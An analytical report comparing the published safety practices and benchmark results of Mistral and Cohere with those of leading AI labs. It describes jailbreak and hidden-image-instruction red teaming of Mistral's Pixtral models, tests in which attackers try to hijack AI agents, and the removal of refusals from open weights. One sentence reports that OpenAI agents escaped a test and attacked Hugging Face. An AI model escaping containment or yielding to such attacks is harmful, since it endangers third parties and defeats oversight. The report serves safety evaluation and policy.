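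Some of these gaps are shared across the industry. No company in the index had asked independent experts to check its own safety evaluations. None had run a human uplift trial, which compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without a model's help, on the flagship model the institute examined. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's sheets are as empty as Mistral's, and Z.ai told the institute it had commissioned no outside testing. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published results on dangerous capabilities and let outsiders test their models before release.

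The entry on outside testing is out of date for Mistral, because security firms and state authorities examined the preview of Large 4 in October, before Mistral released the weights. This improves Mistral's practice, but how much it improves the public record depends on whether Mistral or the testers publish their findings.

In the other domains, the experts had to decide how to treat a lack of information. On governance, some found little to evaluate at Mistral, while others gave weight to the fact that no retaliation against whistleblowers had been reported. On safety frameworks, they gave Mistral a little credit for signing public commitments, though one expert dismissed the commitments as generic. The Future of Life Institute also judged Mistral the most dismissive of frontier AI risks among the nine companies.

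That last judgement concerns opinions as much as practices. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire, which Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not. A company could test its models carefully and still decline to do either. But these are two of 37 indicators, and they can't explain an F for risk assessment.

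The institute did not grade Cohere. It chose companies mainly for the capability of their models, using a public leaderboard from April 2026, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is therefore last among nine prominent developers, and Cohere, Naver or G42 might have scored higher or lower than Mistral.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral told AFP that the institute had designed its method for closed models and that the ranking penalises open weights. It argued that companies that download an open model decide how to set it up and can build the safety controls their situation requires. Mistral also said it complies with the EU AI Act. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that he had expected more from a European company and that the institute had contacted Mistral many times.

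The objection is valid for some indicators. One is whether a provider stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company that keeps its weights closed can refuse or supervise such training, but one that publishes them can do little to prevent it. Marking a model's output so that others can recognise it is also harder when users can modify the model.

Mistral could supply most of the missing evidence however it distributes its models. A developer can test for dangerous capabilities, invite outside testers, publish a safety framework and set up a channel for whistleblowers whether its weights are open or closed. Open weights make testing before release more important, and customers' own controls do not stop people who download a model to misuse it.

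DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also publish many open-weight models, as AFP pointed out, and all three ranked above Mistral. This weakens Mistral's objection, though less than the ranking suggests. The Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership on safety. It also gave the experts a guide to Chinese rules so that they would not judge those companies by Western disclosure habits. In risk assessment, where Mistral has the least on record, all four developers received an F.

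Either the method is unfair to open-weight developers as a group, or these developers publish few tests for severe risks. The second explanation fits the risk assessment sheets better, because the institute found no tests from Mistral, rather than tests unsuited to open models.

### The promises made in Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Mistral, Cohere and other developers promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve companies that kept the promise and six that did not.

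| Home of the developer | Published a framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | Inflection AI |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |
| Elsewhere | Cohere, G42, Naver | Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute |

Three of the five developers from outside the United States and China kept the promise, compared with nine of the ten American ones. The numbers are small, and a single framework from Mistral would raise the first figure to four of five. Still, the best-funded of the five did not keep the promise, while Naver and Cohere did.

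Mistral had published no framework by June 2026 either, according to the Future of Life Institute. It may have one that outsiders have not seen, because it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to supply their frameworks to the AI Office. But in Seoul it promised to publish one. Neither a hospital that runs a Mistral model nor a foreign government can look up which test result would have stopped the model's release.

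### Twelve frameworks compared

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, turned practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria. One criterion is whether the company states the most harm it would accept from each type of risk, for instance in economic damage for cyberattacks or deaths for biological weapons. They scored every framework on every criterion from 0 to 100 percent and gave a firm commitment ("we will") more credit than a loose one ("we may consider"). Other members of the team then checked the scores for consistency.

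| Score for | Cohere | Naver | G42 | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic | Median of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 7% | 7% | 17% | 22% | 32% | 26% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 5% | 7% | 18% | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| Reducing risks | 12% | 8% | 24% | 27% | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Governance | 7% | 17% | 38% | 11% | 35% | 49% | 20% |
| Overall | 8% | 10% | 24% | 20% | 33% | 34% | 18% |

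Cohere has the lowest score of the twelve companies, and Naver has the second lowest. G42 has the third highest, ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and only Anthropic scores higher than G42 on governance. The three mid-sized developers average 14 percent, compared with about 21 percent for the nine American companies. Without G42, the mid-sized average falls to 9 percent.

G42's result needs some caution because SaferAI, which wrote the checklist, also helped write G42's framework. The paper discloses this, but even without bias, a company that gets such help will probably cover more of the checklist. The result still suggests that a developer well behind the frontier can write a framework comparable to those of the largest companies, at least with expert help.

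The scores are low for every company because the paper judges a young industry by the standards of much older ones. It calculates that a company copying the best existing answer to each criterion would score 51 percent. Nearly all the frameworks lack a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and no company scores 25 percent or more on defining how much risk it will accept. Anthropic leads Cohere by 26 points but falls 66 points short of full marks.

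Small differences in the table mean little. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the experts in the AI Safety Index put Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that they read only the frameworks and marked Google DeepMind down for vague commitments, whereas the index also covers research and reports on individual models. Different weights could easily change the order of Naver and Cohere. It is much harder to attribute a gap as wide as the one between Cohere and Anthropic to the scoring method.

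### What Cohere's framework contains

Cohere published its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework in February 2025. It sorts risks into malicious use, such as generating content for cybercrime, and harmful outputs in ordinary use, such as an inaccurate answer that hurts someone. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be in a business that uses Cohere's models.

| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
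|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising job applications for a hiring manager | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing software for a company that holds private data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

The last two likelihoods are low because employers usually control what their staff do with company software. That assumption is reasonable for a bank that runs Cohere's models on its own servers. But Cohere has also released the weights of some models, including Command A, and no employer supervises a criminal who downloads them. Cohere notes that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot, but it gives no estimates for that case.

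The framework gives more detail on ordinary security. Cohere describes access controls, continuous monitoring and penetration tests before major releases, in which hired outside specialists try to break into a system. Customers can choose a stricter or looser setting for what the model may produce. Cohere also tests whether a model refuses harmless requests too often, which can be unfair if, for instance, it refuses to summarise applications in some languages more often than in others. Cohere watches for abuse and can close accounts where it can see how people use its models, but it leaves monitoring to customers who run the models privately.

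Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision on a release to its chief scientist. Naming one person makes responsibility clear, which not every large company does. The experts in the AI Safety Index, for example, criticised Google DeepMind for leaving it uncertain who can stop a release. But Cohere describes no separate risk officer, audit or board committee that could challenge the chief scientist. Independent oversight is also rare in the rest of the industry. Stelling and colleagues found something close to an executive risk officer only at Anthropic.

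### The test for release

Cohere considers a model ready when tests show "no significant regressions" from versions it has already launched, a standard it calls its bright line. The rule is practical because a company can run the same tests on each new model and investigate any result that gets worse. It works well for faults such as biased summaries, which a good model should produce less often than its predecessor.

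Checking only that a new model scores no worse than the old one works badly for dangerous abilities, because these usually grow as models improve. Suppose a new model refuses harmful requests exactly as often as the old one but is twice as good at finding security flaws. It passes because no score has got worse, but each harmful request it fails to refuse can now do more damage. To catch this, a company needs to test the ability itself and set the level at which stronger safeguards become necessary.

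A purely relative rule can also let safety decline gradually. If the current model gives 20 harmful answers on a safety test of 1,000 prompts, a new model that gives 30 is not clearly worse statistically, because a difference of that size could easily be chance. If a company compared each model only with the one before it, five such steps would raise the rate of harmful answers from 2 to 7 percent without a significant regression at any step. A fixed limit of 3 percent would stop the second of those releases. Cohere says it tracks over time the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This would help it notice a slow decline, but its framework sets no fixed limit.

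Anthropic's procedure for Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026, is very different. The company has one threshold for help with producing known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed the model, and Anthropic also gave it long virology tasks and tested whether it could design DNA that evades screening by companies that make DNA to order. Some tests used versions of the model without its usual refusals. The experts found it strong at combining published research but weak at tasks that required new approaches.

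Anthropic could not be confident about whether the model had crossed the lower threshold, but concluded that it was below the higher one. It therefore required at least the protections of ASL-3, its third safety tier. Anthropic had set out this response to an uncertain result in advance, whereas Cohere's framework does not require the test.

Anthropic's framework also has weaknesses. Many of its thresholds depend on judgement rather than numbers. The version adopted in February 2026 weakened an earlier promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and made a pause depend partly on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues scored the framework before that change, so the current version might score lower than 34 percent. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause. In this respect their frameworks have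 moved closer to Cohere's, which contains no such promise.

### Why Cohere left catastrophic risks out

Cohere says it does not set thresholds for biological weapons, self-replication and similar dangers because research on them is immature. It argues that studies of biological risk look mainly at access to information, neglect the other steps an attacker would have to complete, and do not systematically compare language models with the internet, where much of the same information is available. Cohere prefers to work on risks that it can measure or observe today.

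Cohere's criticism of the research had some merit in early 2025, because an attacker who can find a recipe may still fail in the laboratory. Researchers have since begun to run the kind of study that Cohere said was missing. The Future of Life Institute describes a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which people without experience attempted laboratory work relevant to a biological threat. Some could use language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a control group had only the internet. One trial cannot cover every step towards an attack.

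It's also unclear what a developer should do while the evidence is immature. If nobody can say how much a model would help an attacker, the chance that it would help seriously may be small or large. Cohere could reasonably treat a small, weak model as safe without expensive trials. But a short screening test of each new model would cost little and give outsiders some evidence for Cohere's view that catastrophic risks are remote.

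Cohere described the framework, which dates from early 2025, as a first version that it would update. Cohere has since agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha and has raised far more money, so the framework may no longer describe how the company works.

### The promises made at the White House

Cohere also signed an older set of eight voluntary commitments, which the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 on matters such as red teaming, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores the 16 signatories on public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed on about 76 percent of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

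The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69.0 percent, while the eight that signed in September, including Cohere, averaged 44.6 percent. (The individual scores in the paper average 42.9 percent for the second group, so one of them is probably a misprint, but the gap is large either way.) Cohere scored 43.4 percent, close to its group's average, and Mistral did not sign.

The difference between the groups is weak evidence about mid-sized developers. The second group contained Nvidia, IBM, Adobe and Salesforce, which are large companies, and several of its members mainly use or adapt other companies' models. The first group included Inflection, a small American developer, which scored 36.7 percent. Cohere's own score is more informative, but it probably overstates how much Cohere did. Wang and colleagues gave full marks for labelling artificial sound and images to companies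 that made neither. Cohere mainly sold text models, so it probably earned the four points for this without doing anything. On the other 26 indicators it met nine, or 35 percent, while OpenAI met 21, or 81 percent.

Cohere and ten other companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on protecting model weights against theft. The scores measured public evidence of security rather than security itself. Two months after the cut-off date, Cohere stated in its framework that it restricts access to unreleased weights even more tightly than access to its other systems. Limiting such access was one of the three security indicators, so the same research carried out in March 2025 might have given Cohere a point even if its practices had not changed.

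### Disclosure about training

Stanford CRFM measures a different kind of openness, which is how much a company reveals about how its models are built and used. The December 2025 edition of its index gave Mistral's Medium 3 no points on any of the first 26 indicators. These cover the sources, size and languages of the training data, the pay and working conditions of the people who produced some of it, and the computing power and energy used in training.

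Some of the zeros are for partial disclosures. Mistral states in its terms of service that it may train on free users' chatbot conversations unless they opt out, but it scored zero because it does not identify which of its products supplied data for Medium 3. Mistral also documents a crawler that fetches web pages when a chatbot user asks a question, but not how it gathers pages for training. More has since become known about its training hardware, because the number and type of chips used to train Large 3 are public.

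A developer can therefore release a model's weights without disclosing how it trained the model. The weights of Large 4 do not show what text Mistral used or what dangers it checked for before release. Researchers can run new safety tests on the model and still not learn whether Mistral ran the same tests and ignored the results.

Withholding details about training data matters for safety mainly because outsiders need them to check claims about a model, including whether its training compute crosses a legal threshold. It is not in itself an unsafe practice.

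### Practice behind the documents

All these assessments depend heavily on what companies publish, so they can all be wrong in the same direction. If Mistral has a good framework that it keeps private, it loses credit with every assessor. The Future of Life Institute also took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence to prepare the material for its experts, so when both find that Mistral has no published framework, this is closer to one finding than two.

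A company can also publish good commitments and break them. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the customary report on the model. Their scores would not show a broken promise like this, because the researchers credit a company for describing a process and do not check how well it works. A developer could earn points for setting a threshold too high to stop any dangerous model.

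A more serious example is OpenAI, which the experts in the AI Safety Index ranked first for risk assessment, using evidence up to early June 2026. In July its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had published far more about its tests than Mistral had, but this did not prevent an ordinary error in setting one up. Outsiders could still hold OpenAI to the commitments in its documents afterwards, while Mistral's customers would have no such commitments to rely on in a similar case.

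There is strong evidence that Mistral and Cohere publish weaker safety practices, but only moderate evidence that they work less carefully. Publishing test results takes little effort once a company has run the tests, and both companies have an interest in reassuring banks and ministries. If Mistral had run thorough biological tests on Large 3 and found nothing alarming, it would have had good reason to say so. It is therefore more likely than not that Mistral ran few such tests, though a company may also keep results private for fear of helping attackers or creating legal duties.

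An auditor with access to internal records could settle the matter. Illinois's SB 315 would require "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and to publish a redacted version of the report. California's law applies that term only to companies that have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. If Illinois uses the same threshold, the audits will cover the companies that already publish the most and leave out Mistral and Cohere.

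## Whether their models are less safe in use

On public safety tests, Mistral's models comply with harmful requests much more often than the leading laboratories' models do. The Future of Life Institute collected results from four sets of tests in May 2026 for its AI Safety Index. All four used Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, not Large 4. The table compares Large 3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced.

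| Test | What it measures | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Average of five safety tests | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| HarmBench (part of HELM Safety) | Resistance to jailbreaks | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Refusal of requests that break laws or company policies | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| TrustLLM | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
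| Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | Average of six risky behaviours | 34.8 | 42.3 | 69.3 |

### Where the gap is real

Mistral's model matched the leaders or trailed them by up to about ten points on three of the five tests in Stanford's HELM Safety. All three models in the table scored 0.94 on one of these tests, XSTest, which checks among other things that a model still helps with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds. The large gap is on HarmBench, which measures how well a model resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its refusals).

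Mistral's score of 0.14 on BBQ, a test of social bias, is less trustworthy. Each multiple-choice question has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 0.33. The grader accepts only exact matches, and it probably rejected many of Mistral's answers for their format. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on the same test, yet its published average of 0.87 is correct only if that zero is left out. Without BBQ, Mistral's average would rise from 0.67 to about 0.8, fairly close to Gemini's.

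Mistral's result on AIR-Bench is harder to dismiss. The benchmark contains 5,694 requests in 314 categories of risk, from cyberattacks to defamation, and a model should refuse all of them. Mistral's model refused about 40 percent. Its lowest score, 0.21, was for security and operational risks, where Opus 4.7 scored 0.75. The published scores are not fully consistent, since Gemini's overall score is lower than all four of its category scores, but the gap is too wide to depend on this. Open weights do not explain Mistral's low score, because Z.ai also publishes its weights and its GLM 5.1 scored 0.94, slightly above GPT-5.5.

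The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower scores are safer, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. In one test, attackers try to make an AI agent leak secrets or disobey its instructions. Mistral's model scored 90.9 on this test, about twice as high as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and almost the same as DeepSeek's and xAI's models. This matters for Mensch's argument that companies should contain their agents, because containment has to stop more attacks when a model is easier to hijack.

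Another of the six tests uses expert virology questions that a model should refuse because the answers could help someone cause an outbreak. Mistral's model scored 100, the worst possible score, so it apparently refused none of them. But DeepSeek's model also scored 100, Gemini scored 99.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 84, so most of the industry does badly on this test. The test measures only refusals, not the quality of the answers.

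Mistral's model was also badly overconfident on difficult academic questions, with a calibration error of 80.5 compared with 28.1 for Opus 4.7. A model that assigns 90 percent confidence to its answers but is right 10 percent of the time has an error of 80. Part of the gap arises because a weaker model gets more questions wrong. On a test of needlessly harmful behaviour in text adventure games, Mistral's model scored 19.5, slightly better than both leaders.

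### Harm outside the laboratory

Mistral looks better on actual incidents. The Future of Life Institute lists only one involving the company, in 2026, when hackers stole 450 repositories of its source code and training data and threatened to publish them. Mistral confirmed a breach but said it had not affected its core systems or user data. By contrast, families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths in which they say chatbots played a part, and researchers found that xAI's Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, about 23,000 of them depicting children.

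This is weak evidence that Mistral's models are safer. ChatGPT has far more users than Mistral's chatbot, and Mistral sells mostly to organisations, whose staff have less reason to seek this kind of material. Misuse of private copies is also hard to trace to Mistral.

Mistral is the only mid-sized developer in the institute's sheets, so its results cannot represent the group. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, benchmarking of responsible AI is growing but not keeping up with the technology. Developers' own tests are often a poor substitute. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which describes a project to test safeguards by a common standard, notes that developers usually compare a model with its predecessor. This shows whether the model has improved, but not whether it is secure. Cohere's release rule has the same limitation because it is based on regressions from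 earlier versions.

### Enkrypt AI's tests of Pixtral

The most widely reported outside attack on Mistral's safeguards came in May 2025, when Enkrypt AI, an American security company, tested two Mistral models that accept text and images, Pixtral-Large and the smaller Pixtral-12B. Its testers used jailbreaks, including instructions hidden in image files, and human evaluators assessed the results. The AI Track's *Mistral AI Models Under Fire for Generating Harmful Content* reports that 68 percent of the prompts designed to draw out harmful content succeeded.

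Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) reported that the two models produced material on child sexual exploitation at 60 times the competitors' rate, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content at 40 times their rate. Kroet gave the second figure as 18 to 40 times and named the competitors as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The multiples are less precise than they sound. If Pixtral failed 60 times as often as its competitors, they failed at most 1.7 percent of the time, because no model can fail more than 100 percent of the time. At such low rates, a single result can change the multiple a lot. If Pixtral failed on 60 prompts out of 100 and a competitor failed on one, the multiple would be 60, but one more failure by the competitor would halve it. The success rate of 68 percent is more informative because it doesn't depend on how often other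 models failed.

Enkrypt AI also has a commercial interest in the result. The website that hosts its *Multimodal Mistral Safety Report* (2025) advertises products for detecting, removing and monitoring AI risks. According to SecurityBrief UK, the report recommends continuous automated stress tests, guardrails and real-time monitoring, among other measures, and these are much of what the company sells. This interest does not make the tests wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat them.

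Mistral replied that it has a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and called red teaming for such weaknesses essential, according to JikGuard's *Multimodal AI poses new safety risks, creates CSEM and weapons info*. It had already made child-safety commitments with Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual abuse, including assessing its models through measures such as red teaming. But Thorn told Kroet that it was not working with Mistral on red teaming at the time, though the two were in discussions.

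Other Mistral models have had mixed test results. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chat models from "Poor" to "Excellent". Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rates Mistral Large 24.11, from November 2024, as "Fair", the second-lowest grade, but its *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* rates a version from nine months earlier as "Very Good". Either the newer model was less cautious or the two tests used different setups. The benchmark uses single artificial prompts, so it doesn't test whether a model keeps refusing when a user persists over a long conversation.

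The HarmBench result for Large 3 is more relevant than Enkrypt AI's result for Pixtral, because the model is newer and the testers were not selling security products to Mistral's customers. It suggests that weak resistance to jailbreaks was not limited to Pixtral or to Enkrypt AI's methods. It does not show whether Mistral fixed the failures Enkrypt AI found.

### What open weights do to safeguards

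A model usually learns to refuse harmful requests late in its training, after it has acquired most of its knowledge. Further training can weaken the refusals while leaving the knowledge largely intact. A developer that keeps its model's weights closed can supervise this further training. Anthropic, for example, lets customers fine-tune an older, smaller Claude model on Amazon's cloud service, with safety measures in place.

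Researchers have looked for safeguards that survive further training, but the Future of Life Institute found none in the open models of Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Meta or xAI. Some of these companies limit the danger by publishing only their weaker models, as Google and OpenAI also do, but Mistral publishes its strongest ones.

Refusal scores therefore matter most for ordinary users. Someone who impulsively asks for help with a fraud may give up when the model refuses, and a model that refuses 94 percent of such requests will stop more of these people than one that refuses 40 percent. If the weights are open, a determined group with some technical skill can remove the refusals from either model. The risk from that group depends on how much the model can do once it no longer refuses, which none of the four sets of tests measures. Mistral could raise its AIR-Bench score to Z.ai's level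 without much hindering the most dangerous users of its open models.

Who can prevent harm depends on who runs the model.

| Task | Developer runs the model | Customer runs a private copy under contract | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Filter requests and answers | Developer | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Spot misuse | Developer | Customer, among its own users | Whoever runs the copy |
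| Prevent training that removes refusals | Developer | Developer, through the contract | Nobody |
| Withdraw a dangerous model | Developer | Developer, with the customer's help | Nobody |

In the right-hand column, several tasks fall to whoever runs the copy, and if that person is a criminal, nobody does them. Only testing before release stays with the developer throughout. A hospital that chose the model and has staff to look after it can reasonably take over filtering and monitoring.

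### What private deployment adds

A hospital or bank that runs its own copy of a permissive model can make it quite safe. It knows who its users are, can limit what they ask the model to do, and can add a filter. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of harmful answers from any model. At the AIR-Bench rates, Mistral's model would comply with 60 percent of harmful requests, and harmful answers to 6 percent of requests would get past the filter. For Opus 4.7, the figures would be 14 percent without the filter and 1.4 percent with it.

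A careful customer can make up for a weak model, but starting with a strong one is better still. A customer that needs to run the model on its own machines may not have that choice, because Anthropic does not release its models' weights.

Customers also vary in how careful they are. A large bank may have a team to test the filter, while a small clinic may install the model with its standard settings and assume that Mistral has taken care of safety. The benchmark results show roughly how the model would behave at the clinic.

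### How Shieldstral works

Mistral published its own filter, Shieldstral, in the summer of 2026. It is a small model (3 billion parameters) that judges text and images. Most earlier filters sort content into a fixed list of categories. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (*Shieldstral*, 2026) argue that no single list suits everyone, since material that is normal in a tool for security researchers could be harmful on a mental health platform.

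The operator instead writes a question in plain language, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and supplies the content. Shieldstral calculates one number for the answer "yes" and another for "no", and combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

safety score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no).

A high score means that the content probably violates the policy, despite the score's name. If the number for "yes" is 2 and the number for "no" is 0, the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or about 0.88. By default, any score above 0.5 counts as a violation. An operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise that threshold, but the filter will then miss more harmful content.

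Mistral trained Shieldstral on about 54 million examples. Most came from public datasets, but another language model wrote 4.4 million by turning harmless texts into harmful ones. Mistral paired each of these with two questions, one about the harm in the text and one about a similar harm that the text does not contain. For instance, a text about arson might come with one question about violence and another about kidnapping. Shieldstral therefore had to learn which rule a text breaks, not just whether it looks dangerous. In one of Mistral's validation tests with unfamiliar categories, adding these examples raised the score from 61.1 to 84.4 percent.

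These scores are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. With P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

Shieldstral has an average F1 of 84.9 percent on text. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives the figures for competing models.

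| Filter | Parameters | F1 on text |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | 3 billion | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (OpenAI) | 20 billion | 84.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 8 billion | 84.0% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Safety (Nvidia) | 4 billion | 83.3% |
| LlamaGuard-4 (Meta) | 12 billion | 69.1% |

A much smaller model that performs equally well is useful because a filter has to read every request and every answer. OpenAI's filter did better on rules that neither was trained on, scoring 94.1 percent against 91.3, but it writes out its reasoning first, which takes longer. All these results come from Mistral, which also built the test with unfamiliar rules.

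### Shieldstral on ordinary posts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), an outside test of Shieldstral on posts from the social network Bluesky, found that the filter's F1 score depended heavily on which posts it screened. On posts that Bluesky's moderators had already flagged, most of them harmful, its F1 was 0.91. On a random sample, the researchers judged 2.7 percent of posts unsafe, but Shieldstral flagged 34 percent. It caught nearly all the harmful posts, but only about 7 percent of the posts it flagged were harmful, and its F1 fell to 0.13. On the same sample, a general-purpose Mistral model scored 0.35 and Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60.

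Mistral does not intend Shieldstral mainly for social media posts, and it may have performed poorly on Bluesky's long policy because Mistral trained it on short questions. But most requests to a company's chatbot are also harmless. If the filter blocked close to a third of them, staff would complain and the company would probably loosen the filter or turn it off.

### Why a filter cannot replace testing

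The customer also has to install the filter. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that Mistral does not offer Shieldstral as a service, so whoever deploys it must run it on their own machines. It is free to use, and Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* says it needs only a single graphics processor, so cost is not much of an obstacle for a bank. But users can run an open model without the filter, and a criminal would have no reason to install it.

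Even a careful operator may overlook a harm when deciding what a filter should check for. If a pharmaceutical company asks Shieldstral about harassment and leaked personal data but not about biological weapons, the filter may let through an answer that helps an employee make such a weapon. By testing the model before release, the developer can find out whether it is able to give such help while there is still time to withhold the weights.

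Filters can still help with testing. HELM Safety uses other models to grade most answers, and Mistral could use Shieldstral in the same way to sort thousands of responses from a new model before release. Experts would have to verify whether the dangerous answers were correct, since Shieldstral only checks whether a text breaks a rule.

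## Whether the gap comes from means or from choice

Mistral built its own safety filter, but by June 2026 it had published no test of whether its largest model could help someone make a biological weapon. The missing safety work may cost more than a mid-sized developer can afford, or the company may prefer to spend the money elsewhere. Shared testing or a subsidy would help if it lacks the means, but if it has chosen not to test, it would need a legal duty or customers who demand testing.

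The evidence suggests that the gap in inexpensive measures, such as a published safety framework and standard tests, comes from choice. A lack of means better explains the gap in expensive measures, such as trials with human participants.

### What the work costs

Governance capacity is a developer's ability to find, reduce and answer for the risks of its models. It depends on staff, testing, outside checks, security, emergency planning and legal work. Companies seldom publish what they spend on these, so the Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess investment in protecting model weights. But the leading laboratories describe many of their tests, which makes a rough estimate possible.

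Anthropic's cyber tests for Claude Opus 4.7 included 35 hacking challenges with ten attempts each, 1,507 tasks that involved reproducing known software flaws, and 50 types of browser crash with five attempts each, for a total of 2,107 runs. The institute mentions costs as low as $50 per run when Anthropic's Mythos model searched for new flaws and exploited them. At that price, the whole set would cost about $105,000.

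Biological tests need more people. If the eleven outside experts who tested Opus 4.7 each worked for two weeks at $200 an hour, they would cost $176,000. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template for developers, adds thousands of hours of red teaming for any model that could guide amateurs towards a chemical or biological weapon. Two thousand hours at $150 each would cost $300,000. Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a prompt that gets past its safeguards on many different questions.

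The permanent staff cost more than the tests. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its safety centre has at least ten technical employees, who work on jailbreaks, filters and similar product safety. A 24-hour emergency desk needs at least five people to cover the 168 hours in a week. The table also includes three people for legal compliance and uses an assumed cost of $300,000 a year for every employee. The other assumptions are two major models a year and one laboratory trial, in which 100 people work for 200 hours at $50 an hour and the laboratory and supervisors cost the same amount again.

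| Part | Work in the example | Cost per year | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff | 10 people | $3.0 million | Mostly fixed |
| Incident response | 5 people | $1.5 million | Fixed at first, then users |
| Legal compliance | 3 people | $0.9 million | Number of legal regimes |
| Automated cyber tests | 2,107 runs per model | $0.2 million | Models |
| Outside experts | 11 people for two weeks per model | $0.4 million | Models |
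| Red teaming and bounty | 2,000 hours and one prize per model | $0.7 million | Models |
| Trial of help with causing harm | 100 participants | $2.0 million | Trials |

The unrounded total is about $8.6 million, or 3.6 percent of the recurring revenue Cohere reported for 2025 and 0.9 percent of the $1 billion Mistral expects by the end of 2026. The wages and hours are guesses, so the true figure could easily be three times as high. That would be a serious expense for Cohere, at about 11 percent of its 2025 recurring revenue, but still less than 1 percent of the €3 billion Mistral raised in September.

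With m as the number of major models a year, the cost in this example is

cost in millions of dollars = 7.4 + 0.62 × m.

Most of the bill for two models is therefore fixed, and ten models would cost about $13.6 million. Developers may be able to save on some of them, because METR's template allows lighter tests for a model that is no more capable than an older one already considered safe and that brings no new dangers. The developer must know the older model well, including how it was trained. This could help Cohere when it adapts a small model for a new industry, but not Mistral with Large 4, which is much stronger than the models before it.

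The table leaves out the cost of monitoring customers, which grows with use. OpenAI has to monitor traffic from a huge number of ChatGPT users. When a bank runs a Cohere or Mistral model privately, the bank pays for any monitoring.

It also leaves out the protection of model weights, which could be the largest expense. For dangerous models, METR's template calls for the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. That level should stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. But the template, like the Code of Practice, waives strong security for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. Large 4 scores below GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, on the general index, so Mistral could argue that the waiver applies. A developer whose models trail the best open ones can therefore avoid much of this expense without breaking the rules.

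### What an alarming result would cost

A company that publishes its weights may find it much easier to run a test than to act on the result. Under METR's template, a developer presumes that a model is dangerous, and does not publish its weights, if it does about as well on biological tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those three models, all from 2025, could not rule out that the models would give amateurs serious help with a weapon.

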